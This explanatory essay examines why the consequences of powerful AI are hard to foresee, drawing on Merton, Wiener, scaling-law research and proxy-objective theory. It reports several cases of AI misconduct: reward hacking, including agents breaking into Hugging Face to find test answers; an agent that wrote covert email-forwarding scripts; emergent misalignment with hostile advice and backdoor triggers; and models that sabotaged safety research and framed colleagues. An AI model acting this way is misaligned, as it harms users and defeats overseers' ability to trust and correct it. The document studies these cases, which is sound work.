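# Why the unintended consequences of powerful AI systems are hard to foresee and reverse

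## What unintended consequences are and why people fail to foresee them

An unintended consequence of an action is an effect the actor did not aim to produce. It may be harmful or welcome, foreseen or unforeseen. Writers on society have studied such effects since the eighteenth century, mostly in markets, laws and organisations. Artificial intelligence (AI) presents a new kind of case because the software learns its behaviour from data, can do many kinds of work, and runs in thousands of copies faster than people can follow. Whoever releases such software has to guess what it will do in situations nobody has tried, then notice and undo the bad results.

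The program at the core of an AI system is called a model. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that repeatedly adjusts these weights in response to examples. Developers choose the examples and the method of adjustment, but they do not write the weights, and they cannot predict the model's behaviour by reading the weights, as they could by reading a list of rules. The finished weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. Each running copy is called an instance. An instance becomes an agent when someone gives it a task and tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and it takes a series of actions by itself. Deployment means putting a system to real use, outside of testing. A powerful AI system is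 one that can do a wide range of skilled work with little supervision.

### Unintended but foreseen

Everyday speech and much social science treat "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms. Unanticipated outcomes are always unintended, but the political scientist Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that treating the two words as synonyms hides the outcomes people anticipate without intending. He called these "permitted outcomes". For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug doesn't intend its side effects, but knows about them and weighs them against the cure.

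That leaves three possible combinations, since nothing can be both intended and unanticipated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in 2023, includes examples of two of them. OpenAI added safeguards before release, and in most cases the released version behaved much more safely than an early one. OpenAI intended and expected this improvement. The card also warns that GPT-4 can write insecure code, reproduce social biases and give advice on planning attacks. OpenAI did not intend these effects, but it foresaw them and released the model anyway.

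A more recent case is the clearest example of an effect that was neither intended nor anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited use.

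A permitted outcome can be much more serious than insecure code. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with added safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a novice did get that help, the harm would be unintended but anticipated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, commits it to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" them, so some risk will remain for the company to accept.

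Accepting a foreseen risk is not always wrong, since withholding a useful drug also harms people. But de Zwart argues that when a harm was foreseen, the question is why those in charge went ahead, rather than why nobody saw it coming. De Zwart thought the confusion of terms survives partly because it suits people: analysts look clever for exposing what others missed, and officials escape blame for choices they made knowingly. One of de Zwart's examples is Daniel Ellsberg's study of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg found that advisers had told American presidents in striking detail what the outcome would be, although many Americans believed the presidents had stumbled into a quagmire one small step at a time.

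AI companies' lists of risks record some of the harms they foresaw, which makes it easier to check a later claim that a harm was unforeseen. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had stopped treating persuasion, a model's power to change people's minds, as a core risk category. A RAND Europe researcher suggested that OpenAI might now handle persuasion through its usage rules or leave it to society and regulators, while a Brookings fellow called the change "hubris". OpenAI had already named the danger, so a later harm from persuasive models could hardly count as a surprise.

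Surprises can also be pleasant. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a fairly low-key research preview, built on a model that customers were already using, and it became a huge success.

### Merton's five sources of failed foresight

In a 1936 essay, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why purposeful action so often has effects the actor did not expect. Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, calls the essay the first and most complete analysis of the subject. Merton gave five reasons people fail to foresee such effects: ignorance, error, immediate interests, basic values, and predictions that change what they predict.

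Merton distrusted ignorance as an explanation for unforeseen consequences because it seemed so obvious. Saying "we did not know enough" is circular if "enough" only means enough to have foreseen the result. To explain the surprise, we have to identify what kept people from knowing more. One obstacle Merton suggested is that human affairs follow only loose regularities, so the same act can lead to a range of results. Another is that gathering knowledge takes time and effort, and people must often act before gathering more would be worthwhile.

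Both reasons apply to AI. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate or test every use. Learning about a system before release also takes resources, and OpenAI has adopted a policy of "iterative deployment", releasing systems in steps and learning from each. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's reasoning that the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system". OpenAI contrasts this with its older approach, under which it held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The policy may well be sensible, but it means OpenAI chooses to leave some things unknown until after release.

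Sometimes people don't know what caused an unintended consequence even after it happens. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026. An agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but says it is uncertain, that the behaviour grew out of a safety measure, namely training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

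Error is different, because the necessary facts are available and someone gets them wrong. In Merton's account, people can misread the present situation, project it forward incorrectly, choose the wrong action, or carry it out badly. Past success makes error more likely, since people stop checking whether conditions still hold. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a small example from September 2026. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, was using Meta's agent Muse to sell a keyboard. Muse accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had expected Muse to ask before accepting any offer, but had earlier set its permission to "Always". Meta said that Muse had stayed within its privacy controls, but also promised a clearer prompt, which suggests that the mistake was not only Robb's.

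Merton's third source is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which the actor wants the immediate result so badly that he doesn't think about the others. Competition can produce this state in whole industries. Bengio and colleagues define a "race to the bottom" as rivalry driving actors to cut safety precautions step by step. Merton's account fits a hurried company that failed to think about a risk, while de Zwart's fits one that thought about the risk and took it. Telling the two apart usually requires internal records.

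Basic values have a similar effect, but through duty rather than desire. People who believe that an act is right in itself may not ask what follows from it. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which made believers rich and so weakened the austerity that had inspired it. Scientists have such values too, including the belief that incomplete knowledge is better than none. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned against moving from that belief to the assumption that the faster people put new powers to use, the better.

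The last source is specific to human affairs, where people react to public predictions about society. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers defeated itself by helping to spread organised labour, which then slowed the trend Marx described. AI researchers worry about the reverse, a prediction that fulfils itself. Models learn from internet text, which includes a lot of writing about AI turning against people, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* explains the fear that models may form expectations from such text about how an AI behaves.

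Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed AI that behaves badly or well. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI (AI that acts against human intentions) notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it.

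The experiment shows that the mechanism exists in models of that size, but not how much it matters in commercial products, which go through much more training after the initial stage. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that this later training has far more influence, and points out that Anthropic's Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, rather than like a film villain. The disagreement is about how much of the early effect survives the later training. Until that is resolved, people who write about AI risk have some reason to consider whether their text will end up in training data.

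### Wiener's argument about speed

Merton wrote about people and organisations, which act at roughly the pace of the people watching them. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, did not assume that machines would do the same. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wanted to refute the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, so that they can always step in and correct it.

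Wiener described a checkers (draughts) program that learned from the games it played. It gave numerical weights to features of the board, such as pieces lost or freedom to move, and after a number of games it revised those weights to fit the games it had won. With 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it. It could use tactics, and even a balance of priorities, that its programmer had not foreseen.

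Wiener granted that people can perhaps understand any machine eventually, but he argued that nothing guarantees they will do so in less time than the machine takes to act. Criticism of the machine may therefore be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". Being able to switch the machine off is not enough, because people also need to know when to do it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease in which patients fall, even though their muscles may be sound, because they receive no signals about where their legs are.

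A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could make far more bottles than anyone will buy. Its owner could go bankrupt on the unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier, even though nothing in the factory had broken down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this type of harm "accidental" and notes that a system can carry out its task effectively and still produce what its designers sought to avoid.

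Wiener's two examples support different parts of his argument. The checkers program learned surprising strategies and the bottle factory did harm, but in 1960 Wiener had no machine that did both, so the full argument was a forecast.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program of the period, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still judged the fears "largely unjustified", credited computers with a very large contribution to human progress, and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

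Samuel was right that learning involves no magic, but Wiener's argument doesn't require a machine with a will of its own. It requires only that a programmer's rule lead to behaviour the programmer didn't foresee and has too little time to correct. Samuel wrote the rule for adjusting the checkers program's weights, but that did not tell him how the program would play. The good record up to 1981 is real evidence, but it comes from machines that did narrow jobs under close supervision. Wiener also blamed people. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", on the part of people who do not bother to find out what machines can and cannot do.

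### Foreseeing a kind of outcome and foreseeing an event

Wiener's forecasts were uneven. Samuel noted that Wiener had earlier expected automatic factories sooner than they came, and had doubted that machines would soon translate languages or turn speech into writing. Wiener's general warning about fast learning machines holds up much better. He had foreseen a kind of outcome, which is a different ability from predicting particular developments.

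People can foresee that a certain kind of outcome can happen under certain conditions without being able to foresee the specific event, including where, when and how it will happen. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of a certain failure on each task, and failures on different tasks are independent. The chance of at least one failure over *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 50,000, that chance is about 99.3 per cent. Someone who knew these figures could be nearly certain that the failure would occur, but would have no idea on which task. In practice, developers seldom know *p*, and failures may not be independent because copies of one model share flaws.

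Safety engineers make a similar distinction between a hazard, which is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, and the loss that may follow. They can find a hazard, such as an unlocked door, before anything has gone wrong and without knowing what particular loss it might lead to. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this distinction to AI by drawing on past disasters in other industries, and argues that the same organisational failings keep recurring as "unlearned lessons".

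The distinction also bears on responsibility. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of answers. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the behaviour as unexpected, but it also calls reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by means its designers did not intend, a common problem in training and testing. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI could fail to expect this break-in while knowing that the kind of behaviour behind it was common.

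Knowing what kind of unintended consequence might occur is enough to justify standing precautions, such as isolating a system during testing or limiting an agent's permissions. Intervening at the right time also requires people to notice the particular event while they can still act, and in some accidents the damage was done before they noticed. The system must also still be open to change, but technologies tend to be easiest to change before their effects are known.

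## How general ability widens the range of possible outcomes

The more kinds of work a system can do, the harder it is to foresee even the kind of outcome to expect. For example, an agent that chooses between ten options at each step of a 20-step task has 10²⁰ possible courses of action. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,170 years to check them all, so nobody can review the full list before release.

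People mostly care about where paths lead, and the number of paths does not determine the number of possible results. A task with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ paths. If each option adds a number from 0 to 9 to a running total, those paths lead to only 181 possible totals, and about 95 per cent of the paths end between 65 and 115. If each option instead sets one digit of a 20-digit number, every path leads to a different number, so there are 10²⁰ possible results.

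A process can have a predictable end even if its path is unpredictable. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks the ball bounces off. Anyone can still predict that the ball will finish in the hole at the bottom.

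A better measure of the variety of outcomes is how many different states of the world a system can bring about, and how much the differences matter to people. Chess has far more than 10²⁰ possible games, but each ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The outcomes an agent could cause with an email account, a web browser and a company's payment details can't be listed as briefly as the results of a chess game.

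General ability widens the range of possible outcomes partly because skills combine. Ten skills make 45 pairs and a hundred skills make 4,950, though many of these pairs will lead to nothing new. The range also depends on what the model has access to. A model that writes excellent code but cannot run it changes little until somebody uses the code.

Giving a general system a narrow purpose does not necessarily narrow what it can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Players could get the game to discuss any topic if they gave it the right inputs, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

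### Predicting a player better than oneself

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into a different obstacle to prediction when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reproduces his account of the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not extrapolate past the arrival of minds greater than their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed this thought into an argument. In the case of a chess program, it runs as follows:

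1. Chess is too complicated for anyone to know the best move in every position.
2. The program plays better than the person trying to predict it.
3. Anyone who could always predict the program's move could make that move instead, and would then play at least as well as the program.
4. Therefore, the person cannot always predict the program's move.

This conclusion is consistent with people predicting many of the moves, such as an obvious recapture, and it does not apply to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where ordinary players already know perfect play. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could work out the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by doing its calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but the game would be over long before the person finished. Wiener likewise noted that criticism can arrive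 too late to be relevant.

More encouragingly, an outcome can sometimes be predicted even when the steps toward it cannot. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that he could not guess Kasparov's next move, but could predict that Kasparov would beat an ordinary grandmaster. A passenger in an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn a friend will take on the drive to the airport, but can predict that they will get there. Both predictions also require knowing what Kasparov or the friend is trying to do, and that they are good enough at doing it.

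A thought experiment on Arbital shows how much those premises contribute. Suppose a spectator estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and an imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each program's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to play much better over a whole game. If Deep Blue makes a move the spectator thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength the spectator missed, but the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

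This argument is therefore reassuring only if we know the goal. If the passenger doesn't know where the driver wants to go, the driver's skill gives no clue to the destination and only makes the driver more likely to reach it. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would choose moves to win because they had built it to do so. Developers of current models train them on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and cannot tell from the weights what goal, if any, a model has acquired.

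People can still predict some things about a capable system whose goal they don't know. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. An observer could infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for, because very different goals call for the same means. In an email discussion of Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney noted that butterflies survive partly by avoiding all large animals, including people, and suggested that humans might likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour. But predictions this coarse can miss what matters most, just as avoiding people does not protect a butterfly if they drain its meadow.

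The economist Robin Hanson complained in the same exchange that Vinge's idea seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair, because Vinge had said that progress would become less understandable but not how much less or in what ways, and the chess argument doesn't show this either.

The argument has two further limits. Yudkowsky observes that a system can surprise people without being more intelligent than they are, by searching among options they rarely consider. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, expects AI systems to become less coherent as they become smarter, so they may behave unpredictably without pursuing any consistent objective. If he is right, asking about a system's goal will often not help predict the outcome.

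### What developers can predict about a new model

Developers can predict one property of a new language model, its "loss", quite accurately before training it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, the task it learns in its initial training. Ganguli and colleagues describe how loss falls smoothly as developers increase computing power, data and the number of parameters in the right proportions. Formulas for this relationship, called scaling laws, made large models a safer investment because developers could estimate the benefit of a bigger training run before paying for it.

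However, loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a single skill can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. In their clearest example, three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right answer less than 1 per cent of the time. A model with 13 billion parameters was right 8 per cent of the time, and one with 175 billion was right 80 per cent of the time.

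In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called skills of this kind "emergent abilities", meaning that larger models have them and smaller models lack them. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these skills might only seem to appear suddenly because of the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. If the errors are independent, the expected score is *p*¹⁰. When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent to 35 per cent, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump.

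This explains the shape of many curves, but the practical problem remains. Someone who needs a correct sum gets little from an answer with one wrong digit, so usefulness can jump even if the underlying improvement is gradual. Better scoring also does not always produce a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent".

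Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could alter the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, for example, scores improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in another, although the two studies shared several sources of training text.

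Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple formula described accuracy on twelve popular tests:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

Here *Q* is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A* and α are numbers fitted separately for each test. The Apple researchers used smaller training runs to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power, with an average error of about two percentage points. But they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Their forecasts therefore start once a skill has begun to show, which makes the two findings less contradictory than they look.

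Skills that small models don't show at all are harder to forecast, which matters most for safety teams trying to anticipate a dangerous ability. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found a way to forecast such skills by giving the small models help. One of their methods reveals part of a worked solution, so that even a weak model sometimes gets the answer. They measured how accuracy changed with the amount of help and the size of the model, then extrapolated to a large model with no help.

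They tried a version of this method on school mathematics problems, using models that scored near zero without hints. It predicted to within three percentage points the accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power as the largest of these. That model scored 25.9 per cent, and a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

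These results weaken the claim that nobody can forecast sudden abilities. But to make such a forecast, someone must first think of the ability, write a test for it, and provide hints from worked solutions or a stronger model. Forecasts must also account for later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that later training often brings out latent abilities and leaves models trained with similar computing power far apart in performance.

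Predicting a test score is also easier than predicting everything people will find to do with a model. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence can remain unknown until someone happens to provide the right input. In their experiment, language models became better at working as simple recommendation systems as they grew, even with very little data on users' preferences. Testing a finished model can reveal some of these abilities, within the statistical limits of any sample.

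### What computability theory rules out

Some writers claim more broadly that no one can calculate in advance whether a sufficiently general program will cause harm. They draw on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. In 1936 he proved that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem says that no single program can correctly answer, in every case, a question about what a program computes, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem applies to "Does this program ever output the number 7?" but not to "Is this program more than 100 lines long?", which concerns the program's text.

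Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P stops, harms people. The new program causes harm exactly when P stops, so checking it would reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so no such checker can exist.

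The proof is sound, but we can conclude little from it about any particular AI system, because it concerns a checker that must handle all possible programs, including programs written to defeat it. People can easily see that a program which prints "hello" and stops is harmless, and they have proved important properties of much more complicated programs. A cautious checker could also approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, but no theorem rules it out. Time limits also help, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour, even though no method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

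The main obstacles to checking current models for harm are practical. Nobody fully understands the combined effect of a model's weights, and whether an output causes harm depends on what people and other systems do with it. A checker would need to understand those people and systems well, in addition to the program. Better tools could reduce these difficulties, but no tool could overcome Turing's result.

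### The harms and benefits people have listed

Existing lists of harms give a rough idea of how wide the range is. One review of 74 frameworks collected 1,725 risks from AI and sorted most of them into 24 categories, including discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, unemployment, environmental harm and systems that pursue unintended goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess these categories. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see the group's responses, and can then revise their own.

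Each expert could name three categories as top concerns for the next five years. If they had spread their choices evenly, each category would have appeared on 12.5 per cent of the lists. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power on 23.5 per cent. Experts who study AI risk therefore do not agree on one or two main dangers. Some of the harms they rated are ones that attackers intend but developers do not.

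The experts also gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no new precautions specific to AI. With "pragmatic" precautions, every category still had at least a 5 per cent chance. These estimates are weaker evidence than the breadth of concern. A catastrophe could be either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and they gave estimates only for risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters with a proven record often give lower probabilities for extreme outcomes.

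Any classification also leaves out some risks or misplaces them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide risks by cause into deliberate misuse, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and effects that emerge as AI spreads through society, but they note that many documented risks don't fit neatly into one category. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about possible harm to AI systems themselves, but their severity scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment. The experts interpreted the question in different ways, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts.

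A list of AI risks cannot include harms that nobody has thought of. Wei Dai started the list in *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* in 2019, and Daniel Kokotajlo later became a coauthor to keep it updated. It was still gaining entries in August 2021, and one reader suggested adding "something we haven't thought of". Many entries overlap, so there may be fewer distinct risks than entries, but the repeated additions are a reason to doubt that the list is complete.

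The Delphi study covered only harms, so it cannot show how wide the range of benefits is. Sohl-Dickstein expects AI to do far more good than harm, and expects many profound effects to arrive at once. He also admits that he badly misjudged which human tasks AI would take over first. Five years earlier, he would have guessed that producing art from a customer's description would be one of the last, but it was one of the first. Many people who wanted pictures welcomed this, but many illustrators did not.

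Some unexpected abilities are clearly useful, such as the ability of some language models to make recommendations. Limiting a system to its planned uses reduces the number of harmful outcomes it can cause, but it also prevents people from discovering uses like this one. Developers have to decide whether to limit a system before they know which harms they would prevent and which uses they would lose.

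## How training produces behaviour nobody specified

Developers can limit a system's uses, but they don't write its behaviour within those limits. They train the system, and training needs a target that a computer can score. For example, the owner of a video site may want visitors to spend their time well. No program can score that directly, so the owner might have the site's software maximise a proxy objective instead, such as viewing time. Training can go wrong because the proxy omits something people value, or because a model applies what it learned on one task to others that seem unrelated.

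### What a proxy objective leaves out

Suppose a company divides ten units of effort between *a*, which it measures, and *b*, which it does not. The true value of the result is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The company starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, and tells its software to raise *a*.

| Measured *a* | Unmeasured *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
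| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The measured score rises at every step. At first the true value rises too, because the company had been neglecting *a* and had plenty of *b*. Someone who checked at (5, 5) would see that the software had helped, and would probably let it continue. But every step after that lowers the true value, and the last step lowers it by more than the previous four combined. Early success is therefore poor evidence that a proxy is safe to keep pursuing.

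In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that changes the world to raise a score that depends on only some of the attributes a person values. They prove in their first theorem that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and raise the score by using the freed resources on an attribute that counts, so the state would not be final.

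This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall very low. The model also assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute, that every attribute uses up shared resources, and that the robot keeps going until it can't raise its score any further.

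Real systems often don't meet these conditions. Measured and unmeasured goods can improve together while there is still waste to remove, and developers usually stop training long before any theoretical limit. The theorems describe what happens when a system keeps optimising for a fixed and incomplete target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a hypothetical recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these they included in the score, the true value to the designer eventually fell below its starting level.

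They also studied two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything the score omits, which is difficult when nobody can list everything that matters. The other is to check the state of the world at regular intervals and rewrite the score, or switch the robot off. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. The second condition recalls Wiener's argument about speed. The person in the model can also see the true state at each check, but a company that can't measure *b* would not know that it had reached (5, 5).

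A proxy can also fail by rewarding a useful step as though it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can earn a large reward *M* at its goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before earning it again. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of *M*/20 for each moment spent at a stepping stone on the way. If each trip to the goal takes 100 moments, it earns an average of *M*/100 per moment, so the agent gets more reward under the proxy by staying at the stepping stone forever and never reaching the goal.

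### Emergent misalignment

Proxy failures of this kind at least concern the task the developers set. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that prepares a finished model for a particular job, can change behaviour far outside that job. Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI discovered this by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that neither of them mentions.

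Researchers tested whether a model could describe habits it had acquired through training. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was reasonable. It also rated its own alignment at only 40, so the researchers asked it about other topics. It refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but its answers to harmless questions included the claim that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze.

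The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. They saw less of it in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none in GPT-4o mini unless they asked for code.

Control experiments by Betley's team, which the commentary *On Emergent Misalignment* summarises, narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code produced no misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code didn't produce it either when the user in the examples asked for that code for a computer security class. The models apparently learned from the difference between helpfully writing flawed code on request and slipping flaws into a customer's program. Fine-tuning on numbers with sinister associations,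 such as 666, also produced some misalignment. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a certain trigger was present. The resulting model misbehaved only when it saw the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem.

Other groups soon produced the effect without code. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and got malicious answers up to 40 per cent of the time. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated wrong answers in eight fields, from law to car maintenance. Training on each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on the matching correct answers did not. Subtle errors, which are harder to catch by eye, caused slightly more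 misalignment than absurd ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. A score contains far less information than a set of written examples, yet rewarding wrong answers still made the models broadly misaligned. The researchers inferred that general misbehaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. However, when they fine-tuned on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Artificial datasets may therefore exaggerate how often the effect would arise by chance in ordinary use.

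### What researchers expected

Before publishing, Betley's team gave researchers who did not know the results a long list that mixed the real findings with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Mixing them made it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they had expected the results. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers on the whole found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

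After publication, some people on Twitter called the result obvious. Colin Fraser said he had predicted it and was still surprised. He had expected that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but he had not foreseen this specific outcome.

Yudkowsky had not expected the result either, and thought it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to that point. If training a model to write insecure code also makes it malicious, then secure code and good conduct must be connected inside the model, and training for one may support the other. He doubted that the connection would survive in much more capable systems. But the tendency to generalise that produced the antifreeze muffins may also be why models behave decently in many situations their developers never covered.

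### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Many companies train models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the proxy objective is usually to pass a set of automatic tests. A model can pass by solving the problem, but sometimes it can also pass by reward hacking, such as ending the program before the tests run or copying the expected outputs into its code.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat like this. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the procedure. The Anthropic researchers took a pretrained model and told it about tricks, either through hints in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments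 in which the tricks worked, and tested it in unrelated situations.

According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the researchers were not surprised that the models learned to cheat pervasively, but were surprised that the models also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues. Anthropic had earlier studied the narrower question of whether cheating leads to worse cheating. It gave models a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, to see whether those that had learned minor tricks would go on to tamper with their own rewards.

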